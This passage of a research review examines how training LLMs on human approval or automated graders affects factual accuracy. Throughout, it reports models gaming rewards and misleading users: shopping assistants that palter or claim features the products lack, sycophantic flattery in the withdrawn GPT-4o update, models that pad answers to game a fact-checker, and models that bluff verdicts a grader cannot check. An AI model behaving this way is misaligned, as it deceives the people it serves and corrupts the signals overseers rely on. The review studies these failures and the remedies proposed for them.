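Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking they had reproduced, by which they mean rising reward with falling accuracy. Their control run does not support that strong a claim. When they removed the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling. So the new model or the new prompts had already eliminated the fall, and restoring the text accounts for most of the gain. Flat accuracy would also be compatible with the original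 finding, in which approval rose and correctness did not. Only a new human study could show whether evaluators still accepted more wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one. They also did not retrain the programming model, though they found that the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues have said that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack full information. This defence isn't in the published paper. It seems reasonable for the judge, who is in much the same position as a person asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. It is less convincing for the model, since a developer who noticed that most training questions were unanswerable would presumably fix them. Still, users do ask chatbots questions whose answers the models never learned, and a model is then about as badly placed as one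 given a truncated passage.

The rater arithmetic suggests why the two versions might come out differently. With the passage cut, the model could gain approval only by raising *a*. If this is correct, approval training should do the most harm on questions that neither the model nor the rater can answer. The corrected run changed several things at once, so it is only suggestive on this point.

### A shopping assistant that says yes

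A second group, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), found a large increase in false statements themselves. *Machine Bullshit* takes its title term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech made without caring whether it is true. The paper's main test, Marketplace, is a simulated shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can see the prices of three products but not their features. The assistant has a table of the features and answers the customer's questions.

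For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers took the cheapest product and prepared three versions of the table, in which the product had the requested feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. A language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the table shows | Assistant claims the feature is present | Assistant reports the table correctly |
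|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Averaged over the three versions, correct reports fell from 71% to 44%. This is a factuality regression in the full sense, because the same model took the same test before and after RLHF. As predicted, "I don't know" answers also nearly disappeared. In a source-based task like this one, a model that ignores its table and answers yes to everything will still be right whenever the product happens to be suitable, and the customer cannot tell during the conversation whether it used the table.

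Liang and colleagues asked the assistant multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability it gave each option as a measure of its internal belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between this belief and what the assistant claimed. The index is 0 when the claims perfectly follow the beliefs or perfectly invert them, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two are uncorrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Option probabilities are a rough proxy for belief, but the result adds to the GPT-4 finding about calibration because it suggests that a model's statements can become less reliable even when the model still has the relevant information.

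The researchers also looked for four kinds of misleading speech. Empty rhetoric is flowery language without content, and weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say". Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. An unverified claim is an assertion without evidence. They measured all four on Marketplace and two other benchmarks. BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios with assistants in 100 different roles, and Political Neutrality covers political opinions, conspiracy theories and human rights.

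| Increase after RLHF | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

The increases were several times smaller outside the shop, where the models had not been trained, and the ranking changed. The large increases therefore reflect specialisation in pleasing shoppers and are a poor guide to how much RLHF changes a general assistant.

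Only unverified claims resemble what hallucination tests usually measure. Paltering consists of true statements, so a fact-checker would miss it. Paltering may be more harmful than unverified claims. In a regression on how well customers' purchases turned out, scored from −1 to 1, the estimated harm from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 points after RLHF, while the harm from unverified claims stayed at about 0.55.

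The category counts are less reliable than the figures for claims about features. A language model did the labelling, and the people Liang and colleagues recruited to check it barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The automated labels matched their majority verdict in 70 to 90% of cases.

### Who gave the approval?

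No human rated the conversations used to train the models in *Machine Bullshit*, although the paper describes the models as trained with human feedback. The models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In that paper, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistant, decided what to buy and chose the more satisfying of two conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task this way.

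The experiment shows the effect of training a model on the approval of a judge who cannot see the product table. A study with 200 people partly tests whether human customers would have given the same ratings. Half of them shopped with an assistant trained on immediate approval, and half with one trained on ratings given after the outcome of the purchase was known. When they left the conversation, the two groups were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether their purchases met their requirements, satisfaction in the first group dropped to 2.65, and 64% of buyers regretted the purchase. In the second group, satisfaction was 3.71 and 23% regretted the purchase.

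People were evidently no better than the simulated customer at noticing the problem during the conversation. But no group in the study used the assistant as it was before either kind of training, so the study cannot show that RLHF raised human approval. Wen and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence on that point, while the shopping experiment provides stronger evidence on how often false statements occur. Neither experiment alone shows that training on people's ratings leads to both more false statements and higher human approval.

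### Giving raters better information

Liang and colleagues trained the second assistant in that test with a remedy they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the conversation, the simulated customer makes a decision, and a language model simulates the result, for example that the new television lacks 8K resolution. The customer rates the assistant only after learning the result.

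The reasoning is that an immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the assistant can inflate. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said about the product, so exaggeration no longer raises the rating. Even an inaccurate simulation would have this advantage, as long as its mistakes do not depend on what the assistant said.

The researchers scored real benefit as −1 if the customer bought a product that failed their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. The human shoppers averaged −0.16 with the assistant trained on immediate approval and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight. In simulation, too, ordinary RLHF steadily reduced benefit while raising satisfaction, whereas training with hindsight raised both.

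The effects on general hallucination tests were smaller. On TrustLLM, a benchmark where a higher score means fewer hallucinations, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight training. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the harm from RLHF extends beyond the shopping task. A drop of 0.01 is weak evidence for that, and the 0.06 improvement after hindsight training is clearer.

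Hindsight, full passages and the reward for true correctness all work in roughly the same way, by giving the judge information that the model's wording cannot change. Without such information, more effort from the judge may achieve little. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run any test they liked, but their extra tests did not prevent their mistakes. Hindsight also depends on an error having noticeable consequences. A television with the wrong resolution disappoints its buyer, but a wrong birthday in a biography may never affect the reader, in which case a later rating would be no more accurate than an immediate one.

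### From experiments to deployed models

These experiments show that training on approval can make a model's errors more persuasive and, at least with a simulated rater, more frequent. They used models with seven or eight billion parameters, narrow tasks and rewards with known flaws. Commercial releases usually involve many changes besides the rater, so the same problems in a new chatbot could have another cause.

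In a study of invented citations, Naboulsi built a simple artificial rater that judged citations only by surface features, not by whether the cited works existed. It preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A developer who trained a model with such a rater would be rewarding fabrication. But the developers of those models may not have used anything like it, and a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply more references when asked. To show that rewarding approval made a deployed model less accurate, researchers would need to retrain it under controlled conditions, as Yu and colleagues describe, with a better-informed rater in one of the runs.

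## Studies of ratings and user signals: confident and long answers

If training on approval makes models less truthful, the problem should already be visible in the ratings. Researchers can check this without training a model, by varying the wording of answers and seeing how people and reward models judge them. These studies support a weaker claim than the one in *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025). The essay argues that raters reward fluency and penalise doubt, which leaves "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", but it contains no data of its own.

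### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of paid annotators marked each answer for ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. In a regression of the scores on the error marks, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but much less, so a model that answers wrongly will on average lose fewer points than one that refuses.

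For their main experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction telling the models to write either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously, as if they did not know the topic. Annotators again marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

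| Hidden instruction | Annotators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were the most accurate of the three sets according to the annotators' marks, but the least accurate according to the researchers'. The annotators reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in the assertive ones.

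The researchers' column is weaker evidence than the annotators'. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they checked 300 answers across five instructions, so each percentage is based on at most 60 answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The annotators' column is harder to dismiss because they marked fewer errors as the wording became more assertive, even though the true error rate, as far as anyone could tell, did not fall.

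The annotators' error rate hardly changed, however, when the hidden instruction asked for technical vocabulary instead of simple words (4.4% against 5.1%). More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since good answers may sound more assured.

### Raters dislike doubt more than they like certainty

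Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four public datasets of chosen and rejected answers, one of them synthetic. They expected raters to prefer expressions of certainty, but these were slightly more common in the rejected answers (2.95%) than in the chosen ones (2.72%). Expressions of uncertainty were also more common in the rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, hedged answers won 9% less often than plain ones.

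A second experiment suggests that plain statements do so well because readers take them as confident. Twenty-five people saw questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", then decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened with an expression of certainty, equally often when the opening was plain, and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. A model can therefore gain approval by leaving out "I'm not sure", even if it never claims to be certain.

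The raters may not have been making a mistake. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine chatbots four-option questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. Raters who mark down hedged answers may therefore partly be penalizing inaccuracy. The dataset comparison did not control for correctness, so the penalty for hedging itself could be smaller than 9%.

### Reward models and stated confidence

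A reward model may favor plain answers over hedged ones more strongly than the people whose ratings it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues scored replies with a public reward model trained on the same four datasets. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The formula that converts score gaps into predicted preferences gives a 99.7% chance that raters choose a plain opening over a hedged one, based on the gap of 5.89. The choices in the data were far less lopsided. However, the scored replies broke off before naming a city, and reward models are trained on few unfinished sentences.

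In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test that varied only the stated confidence. They made two copies of each answer from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and ended one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for answers the test set labels as worse, where low confidence would have been the honest choice. When the worse answer in a pair had high stated confidence and the better answer had low, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than before the confidence numbers were added.

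In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank after ordinary RLHF in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because accuracy rose. This only partly supports the paper's statement that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration.

Correcting the reward had a clearer effect. In one method, the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. In another, they adjusted the reward model's scores without retraining it, so that stating high confidence raised the reward only when the answer scored above the recent average. On one set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the gap was 17.3 percentage points after ordinary RLHF, 12.1 with the retrained reward model and 4.6 with the adjusted scores. Accuracy was between 76% and 77% in all three cases.

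Neither method needs an answer key, so both are inexpensive. But both measure the quality of an answer by the raters' preferences, or a reward model's estimate of them. If the raters liked a false answer, the corrected reward will still be higher when the model is confident about it.

### Preferences that do not hold still

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether ratings reflect settled preferences, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, picked the better one and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

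One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This shows that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor safeguard, because they can write a sensible justification for either answer. It does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The explanation page showed only one answer, and people may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they liked even if they did not choose at random.

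Language models used as judges have a different weakness, which is that they often change their choices under pressure. After fifteen models had each chosen between two answers, Wu told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine of them accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. But when Wu reported their choice correctly and pushed them to change it, the typical model did so about 91% of the time.

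Wu also trained reward models on ratings with some labels deliberately flipped. Flipping 10% at random lowered accuracy on the usual test by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. With 30% flipped, the reward signal remained largely intact if the affected pairs had a clear winner, but almost vanished if they were close calls. Raters who don't look up the facts are likely to find the choice between a true answer and a plausible false one a close call, so the labels on such pairs may matter most for factual accuracy.

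Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that ratings in two datasets were unstable. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They studied value judgments, on which people may have no settled opinion, and they accept that ratings are probably sound when one response is clearly better. Factual questions, such as a date or a dosage, have right answers, but a rater who doesn't know the answer must still choose, with little to go on except the wording and length of the responses.

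### How much of the reward is length

Length is the main alternative to confidence as an explanation of what ratings reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter models with RLHF on three sets of preferences: human ratings of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on the technical site Stack Exchange, and automatically generated preferences between chat replies (RLCD). To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length.

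| Preference data | Average length (tokens) | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the SFT model, so 50% would mean no improvement. On this measure, a reward that ignored content entirely did about as well as one fitted to preferences. However, the judges were language models used in place of people, and they may be biased towards long answers. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model and submitted the longest, it won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time in the three settings, so training towards a target length evidently changed more about the answers than their length.

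As with hedging, the reward models showed a stronger bias than the preference data. The data favored longer answers only modestly, in 56% of the WebGPT pairs, 60% of the Stack Exchange pairs and 63% of the RLCD pairs, but the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Balancing the data so that long and short answers were preferred equally often removed the correlation for WebGPT and Stack Exchange but left it at 0.62 for RLCD.

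Wu's results with flipped labels point to one reason. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 when half were flipped, though the comparison is approximate because Wu uses different correlation measures for the two figures. With half the labels flipped at random, the data favour neither long nor short answers, so the bias toward long answers must come from the reward model itself, which apparently relies on length when the ratings provide no better signal. Random errors in ratings can therefore produce a consistent bias.

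Users also tend to vote for longer answers. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. In *Does style matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang adjusted the ranking formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

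The correction can go too far. If users prefer a longer answer because it explains more, treating length as mere style discounts some real quality. Neither the votes nor Singhal and colleagues' win rates involved checking facts, so this evidence shows that people prefer longer answers, but not how length affects accuracy.

### More claims or worse claims

A new model may write longer answers and also make more errors per claim. Suppose an old model makes 20 claims per answer and 5% are false, which is one false claim. Its successor makes 36 claims and 7.5% are false, which is 2.7. The increase of 1.7 splits into three parts:

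- 16 extra claims at the old error rate: 16 × 5% = 0.8
- a higher error rate on the original 20 claims: 20 × 2.5% = 0.5
- the higher error rate on the extra claims: 16 × 2.5% = 0.4

The added length may explain all 1.7 additional false claims, rather than just 0.8 of them with some loss of accuracy explaining the rest. The totals would be the same if the new model were as accurate as the old one on the first 20 claims, with one false, and the other 1.7 false claims were all among the 16 extra ones. The extra claims would then have an error rate of about 11%. This could easily happen, because a model asked for more detail soon runs out of well-known facts and moves on to obscure ones.

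So the earlier prediction that pressure for length leaves the error rate per claim unchanged holds only if the added claims are as easy as the original ones, and a rising rate does not rule out length as the cause. To test whether length explains the rise, an evaluator has to compare the models on the same core facts, for instance by checking only the claims that both answers make. This matters for o3 because OpenAI linked its higher error count to its making more claims overall.

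Asking for shorter answers increased errors in some models on the Phare benchmark, run by Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems. This contradicts another prediction of a simple length account, that asking for shorter answers should reduce errors. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (2025) reported that instructions to be concise lowered resistance to hallucination by up to 20% in the worst cases. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the models that did worse.

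The likely reason is that the questions differ. A good reply to a request to explain briefly why Japan won the Second World War has to reject the premise and say what actually happened, which takes more words than going along with it. Under a tight limit, the correction gets cut. A request for a biography usually has no false premise to correct, and a shorter biography just contains fewer claims.

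Longer answers can therefore increase or reduce errors. Extra words add claims that may be false, but they also leave room for corrections and caveats. Similarly, annotators in Hosking and colleagues' data marked more factual errors in both the shortest and the longest answers. A product team that limits length to save money or make a chatbot feel brisk could raise the error rate on misleading questions while lowering the number of false claims in open-ended answers.

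Phare's results show that a short answer is not necessarily safe, and that a length limit is not a neutral control when the test questions contain false premises. Because Giskard changed an instruction and not the models, the results do not show that training models to write at length makes them more truthful. Giskard also found that the models users liked best on LMArena were not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination.

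### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval changing a commercial chatbot is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI published no new benchmark results with it, saying the improvements were hard to quantify.

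OpenAI trains such updates with a mixture of reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to this mixture. It also changed the use of fresher data and of memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, described by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

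OpenAI had only weak warning signs before release. The new version did well on the company's standard behaviour tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

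By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model had flattered people, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI said its concerns included mental health and emotional over-reliance. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

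OpenAI documented flattery, which can include factual errors, such as agreeing with someone's false belief. But neither statement reports a rise or fall on any test of factual accuracy. Outside researchers had little chance to measure one, because the update was available in ChatGPT but not through the programming interface that evaluators normally use, and it was withdrawn within days. Restoring the old version also reversed every change at once, so researchers cannot tell from this episode how much the clicks contributed.

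The episode is better evidence about incentives. OpenAI used user approval as a reward during training and again as a reason to release the model. The trial before release measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, none of which would reveal a false statement that the user believed. OpenAI had tests for hallucination at the time, but used them mostly to track overall progress, and a bad result did not by itself stop a release. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

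## Training experiments that reward automated grading

OpenAI combined user clicks with several other rewards in the GPT-4o update, so that episode can't show what automated grading does by itself. Other researchers have trained models without human raters. If those models also state more falsehoods after training, human approval isn't necessary to cause the increase.

### Mathematics training and lost refusals

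In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A program gave a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but that reply always received 0.

The researchers tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains mathematical word problems, and SelfAware contains 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. For the third set, they had OpenAI's o3-mini model make competition problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition vague. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must use the average of the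 remaining numbers to find the erased one. Without the words "starting from 1", the problem has no single solution. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets, in some cases by more than 80%. These falls are relative, and the models' average refusal rates before training were no higher than about 20%. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 30% of the UMWP problems to refusing 8%. The fall on SelfAware is the most relevant to factual errors. The training problems were all mathematical and meant to be solvable, but the models also became more likely to answer factual questions that have no answer, as the automated-grader explanation predicts.

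Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, 2023 competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
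| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

On four other mathematics tests, no model lost more than five points. The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

The researchers conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but their tests can't show this for factual questions. All the answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that said "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would have scored 100% on SelfAware.

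Fine-tuning on another model's outputs can also remove most abstentions, even without reinforcement learning. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the factual questions that three related 14-billion-parameter models left unanswered. The ordinary chat model left 1,136 unanswered, a version fine-tuned on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 left 102, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. However, DeepSeek's developers had trained R1 with automated rewards, so the fine-tuned version may have picked up a tendency to answer that those rewards created.

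### The same grader with different payoffs

A more direct test would use factual questions and change only the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, did this with two models and a benchmark of factual questions called CRAG. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer. The prompt told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The researchers compared two rewards:

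- Binary: +1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else.
- Three-valued: +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", −1 for a wrong answer.

The binary reward is the usual 0/1 rule on another scale, so training can make abstaining less likely but never more likely. Under the three-valued reward, training makes an abstention more likely whenever the other answers sampled for the question are wrong.

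These are the averages over CRAG and three other sets of questions, with the models answering from memory:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
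| Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

With the binary reward, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by about ten percentage points in both models, although accuracy also rose. The error rate among attempted questions hardly changed. The automated-grader explanation predicts this pattern, in which the models replaced abstentions with guesses about as reliable as their earlier answers.

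When Wei and colleagues supplied documents that might contain the answer, the results were less consistent. Training with the binary reward raised Llama's accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2% and lowered the share of questions it got wrong from 54.1% to 47.7%. For Qwen, that share still rose, from 46.5% to 50.1%. So a model that stops abstaining can make fewer errors if training improves its answers enough.

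The three-valued reward cut errors sharply, but it also reduced the number of questions answered. Working from memory, Qwen abstained on more than two thirds of the questions, and its share of right answers was four percentage points lower than before training.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. On CRAG with documents, Llama answered 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8% of questions incorrectly, and its accuracy, calculated from the reported scores, was 57.7%, 56.6% and 50.5%. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and accuracy by about one point. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced errors by only 3.6 more points and accuracy by about six.

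The learned threshold did not transfer perfectly to MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions. The Llama model trained with the three-valued reward was right on only about a third of the MuSiQue questions it answered from memory. At that success rate, abstaining would have earned a higher average reward.

### Stating confidence instead of abstaining

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a different approach. Their model always answers, but it also states how confident it is. The reward, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is

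c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and that highest reward is p². Because p² grows with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its actual probability of being right. Some other penalties for miscalibration could reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

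The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs. Accuracy was similar with the ordinary 0/1 reward (63.0%) and RLCR (62.1%), but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points with the ordinary reward and 3 with RLCR.

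On six tests outside the training task, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after the 0/1 reward and 21 after RLCR. Accuracy on those tests was 53.3%, 53.9% and 56.2%, respectively. The 0/1 reward made the model's confidence less trustworthy on unfamiliar material but did not make its answers less accurate. This fits the prediction that such rewards add few errors when a model already answers every question.

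RLCR labels errors but does not remove them. More than a third of the HotpotQA answers were still wrong, and someone has to use the confidence figure to filter them. For one mathematics variant, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on 500 examples with discussions of uncertainty written by DeepSeek R1. It was the best-calibrated model they trained on mathematics, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model and 50.9% for RLCR without the fine-tuning. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of what it had learned.

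### Rewarding the facts in a long answer

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer to compare with. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore graded long answers with VeriScore, an automated fact-checker. It splits an answer into claims, searches Google for each one, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. The original software took about two minutes per answer, and the researchers, most of them at Meta, cut this to under five seconds so that they could use it during training. Their full reward is

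F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

Here *T* is the number of claims and *F* is the number of those that are supported. *W* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the reward depends on detail and general quality, respectively.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six tests:

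| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy of claims only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

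The model in the third row did best on factual accuracy, but GPT-4o, which judged the answers for the last column, preferred them to the starting model's only 36.9% of the time. The model had raised its factual score by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

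Chen and colleagues chose the fourth version as their main model. Compared with the starting model, it made half as many unsupported claims and 23% more supported ones. Its λ is zero, so the extra detail did not come from a reward for detail.

The last two rows also test the explanation that pressure for longer answers causes more errors. Rewarding more claims raised the number of unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer, while the share of claims with support barely changed (68.1% against 67.0%). The explanation predicts this pattern of more false claims per answer at a nearly constant error rate per claim, and here an automated reward produced it.

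VeriScore provided both the training signal and the final test scores, though it used different models for each. No person checked the answers, so part of the improvement may reflect what VeriScore tends to count as supported. A claim it marks as unsupported may also still be true, since the search may have missed the evidence.

### Paying for a claim that the grader does not check

The graders described so far compared answers with a reference or searched for evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov studied graders that reward one kind of claim without checking it. In their programming task, a model reads a short Python function and its specification and judges whether the function is correct. Half of the functions are correct, and the rest contain one small change, such as n − 2 where n − 1 belongs.

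The model can answer BUGGY and supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm by running the function. It can also answer CORRECT, which tests cannot prove because a function may pass them all and still contain a bug. The reward is *b* for CORRECT, *r* for BUGGY with a working counterexample, and zero for BUGGY with a counterexample that doesn't work. The researchers had tests that would expose every bug but left them out of the reward, so that each buggy function could represent one whose bug the tests miss.

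When a function is buggy, a model that bluffs by answering CORRECT always receives a reward of *b*. If it instead looks for a counterexample, it receives *r* when it finds one that works, which happens with probability *p*, so an honest attempt yields *pr* on average. Training should therefore preserve honesty when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. For example, if *r* = 1 and *p* = 0.7, a reward of 0.8 for answering CORRECT would teach the model to bluff, but a reward of 0.5 would not.

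Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, with models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. Four settings used logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The honest verdict was that the conclusion does not follow, supported by a complete list of those that do. A run counted as collapsed if it ended with honest verdicts on 20% or fewer of the relevant items. With *p* measured before training, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. For the two programming models, single runs narrow the threshold only to between 0.95 and 2.

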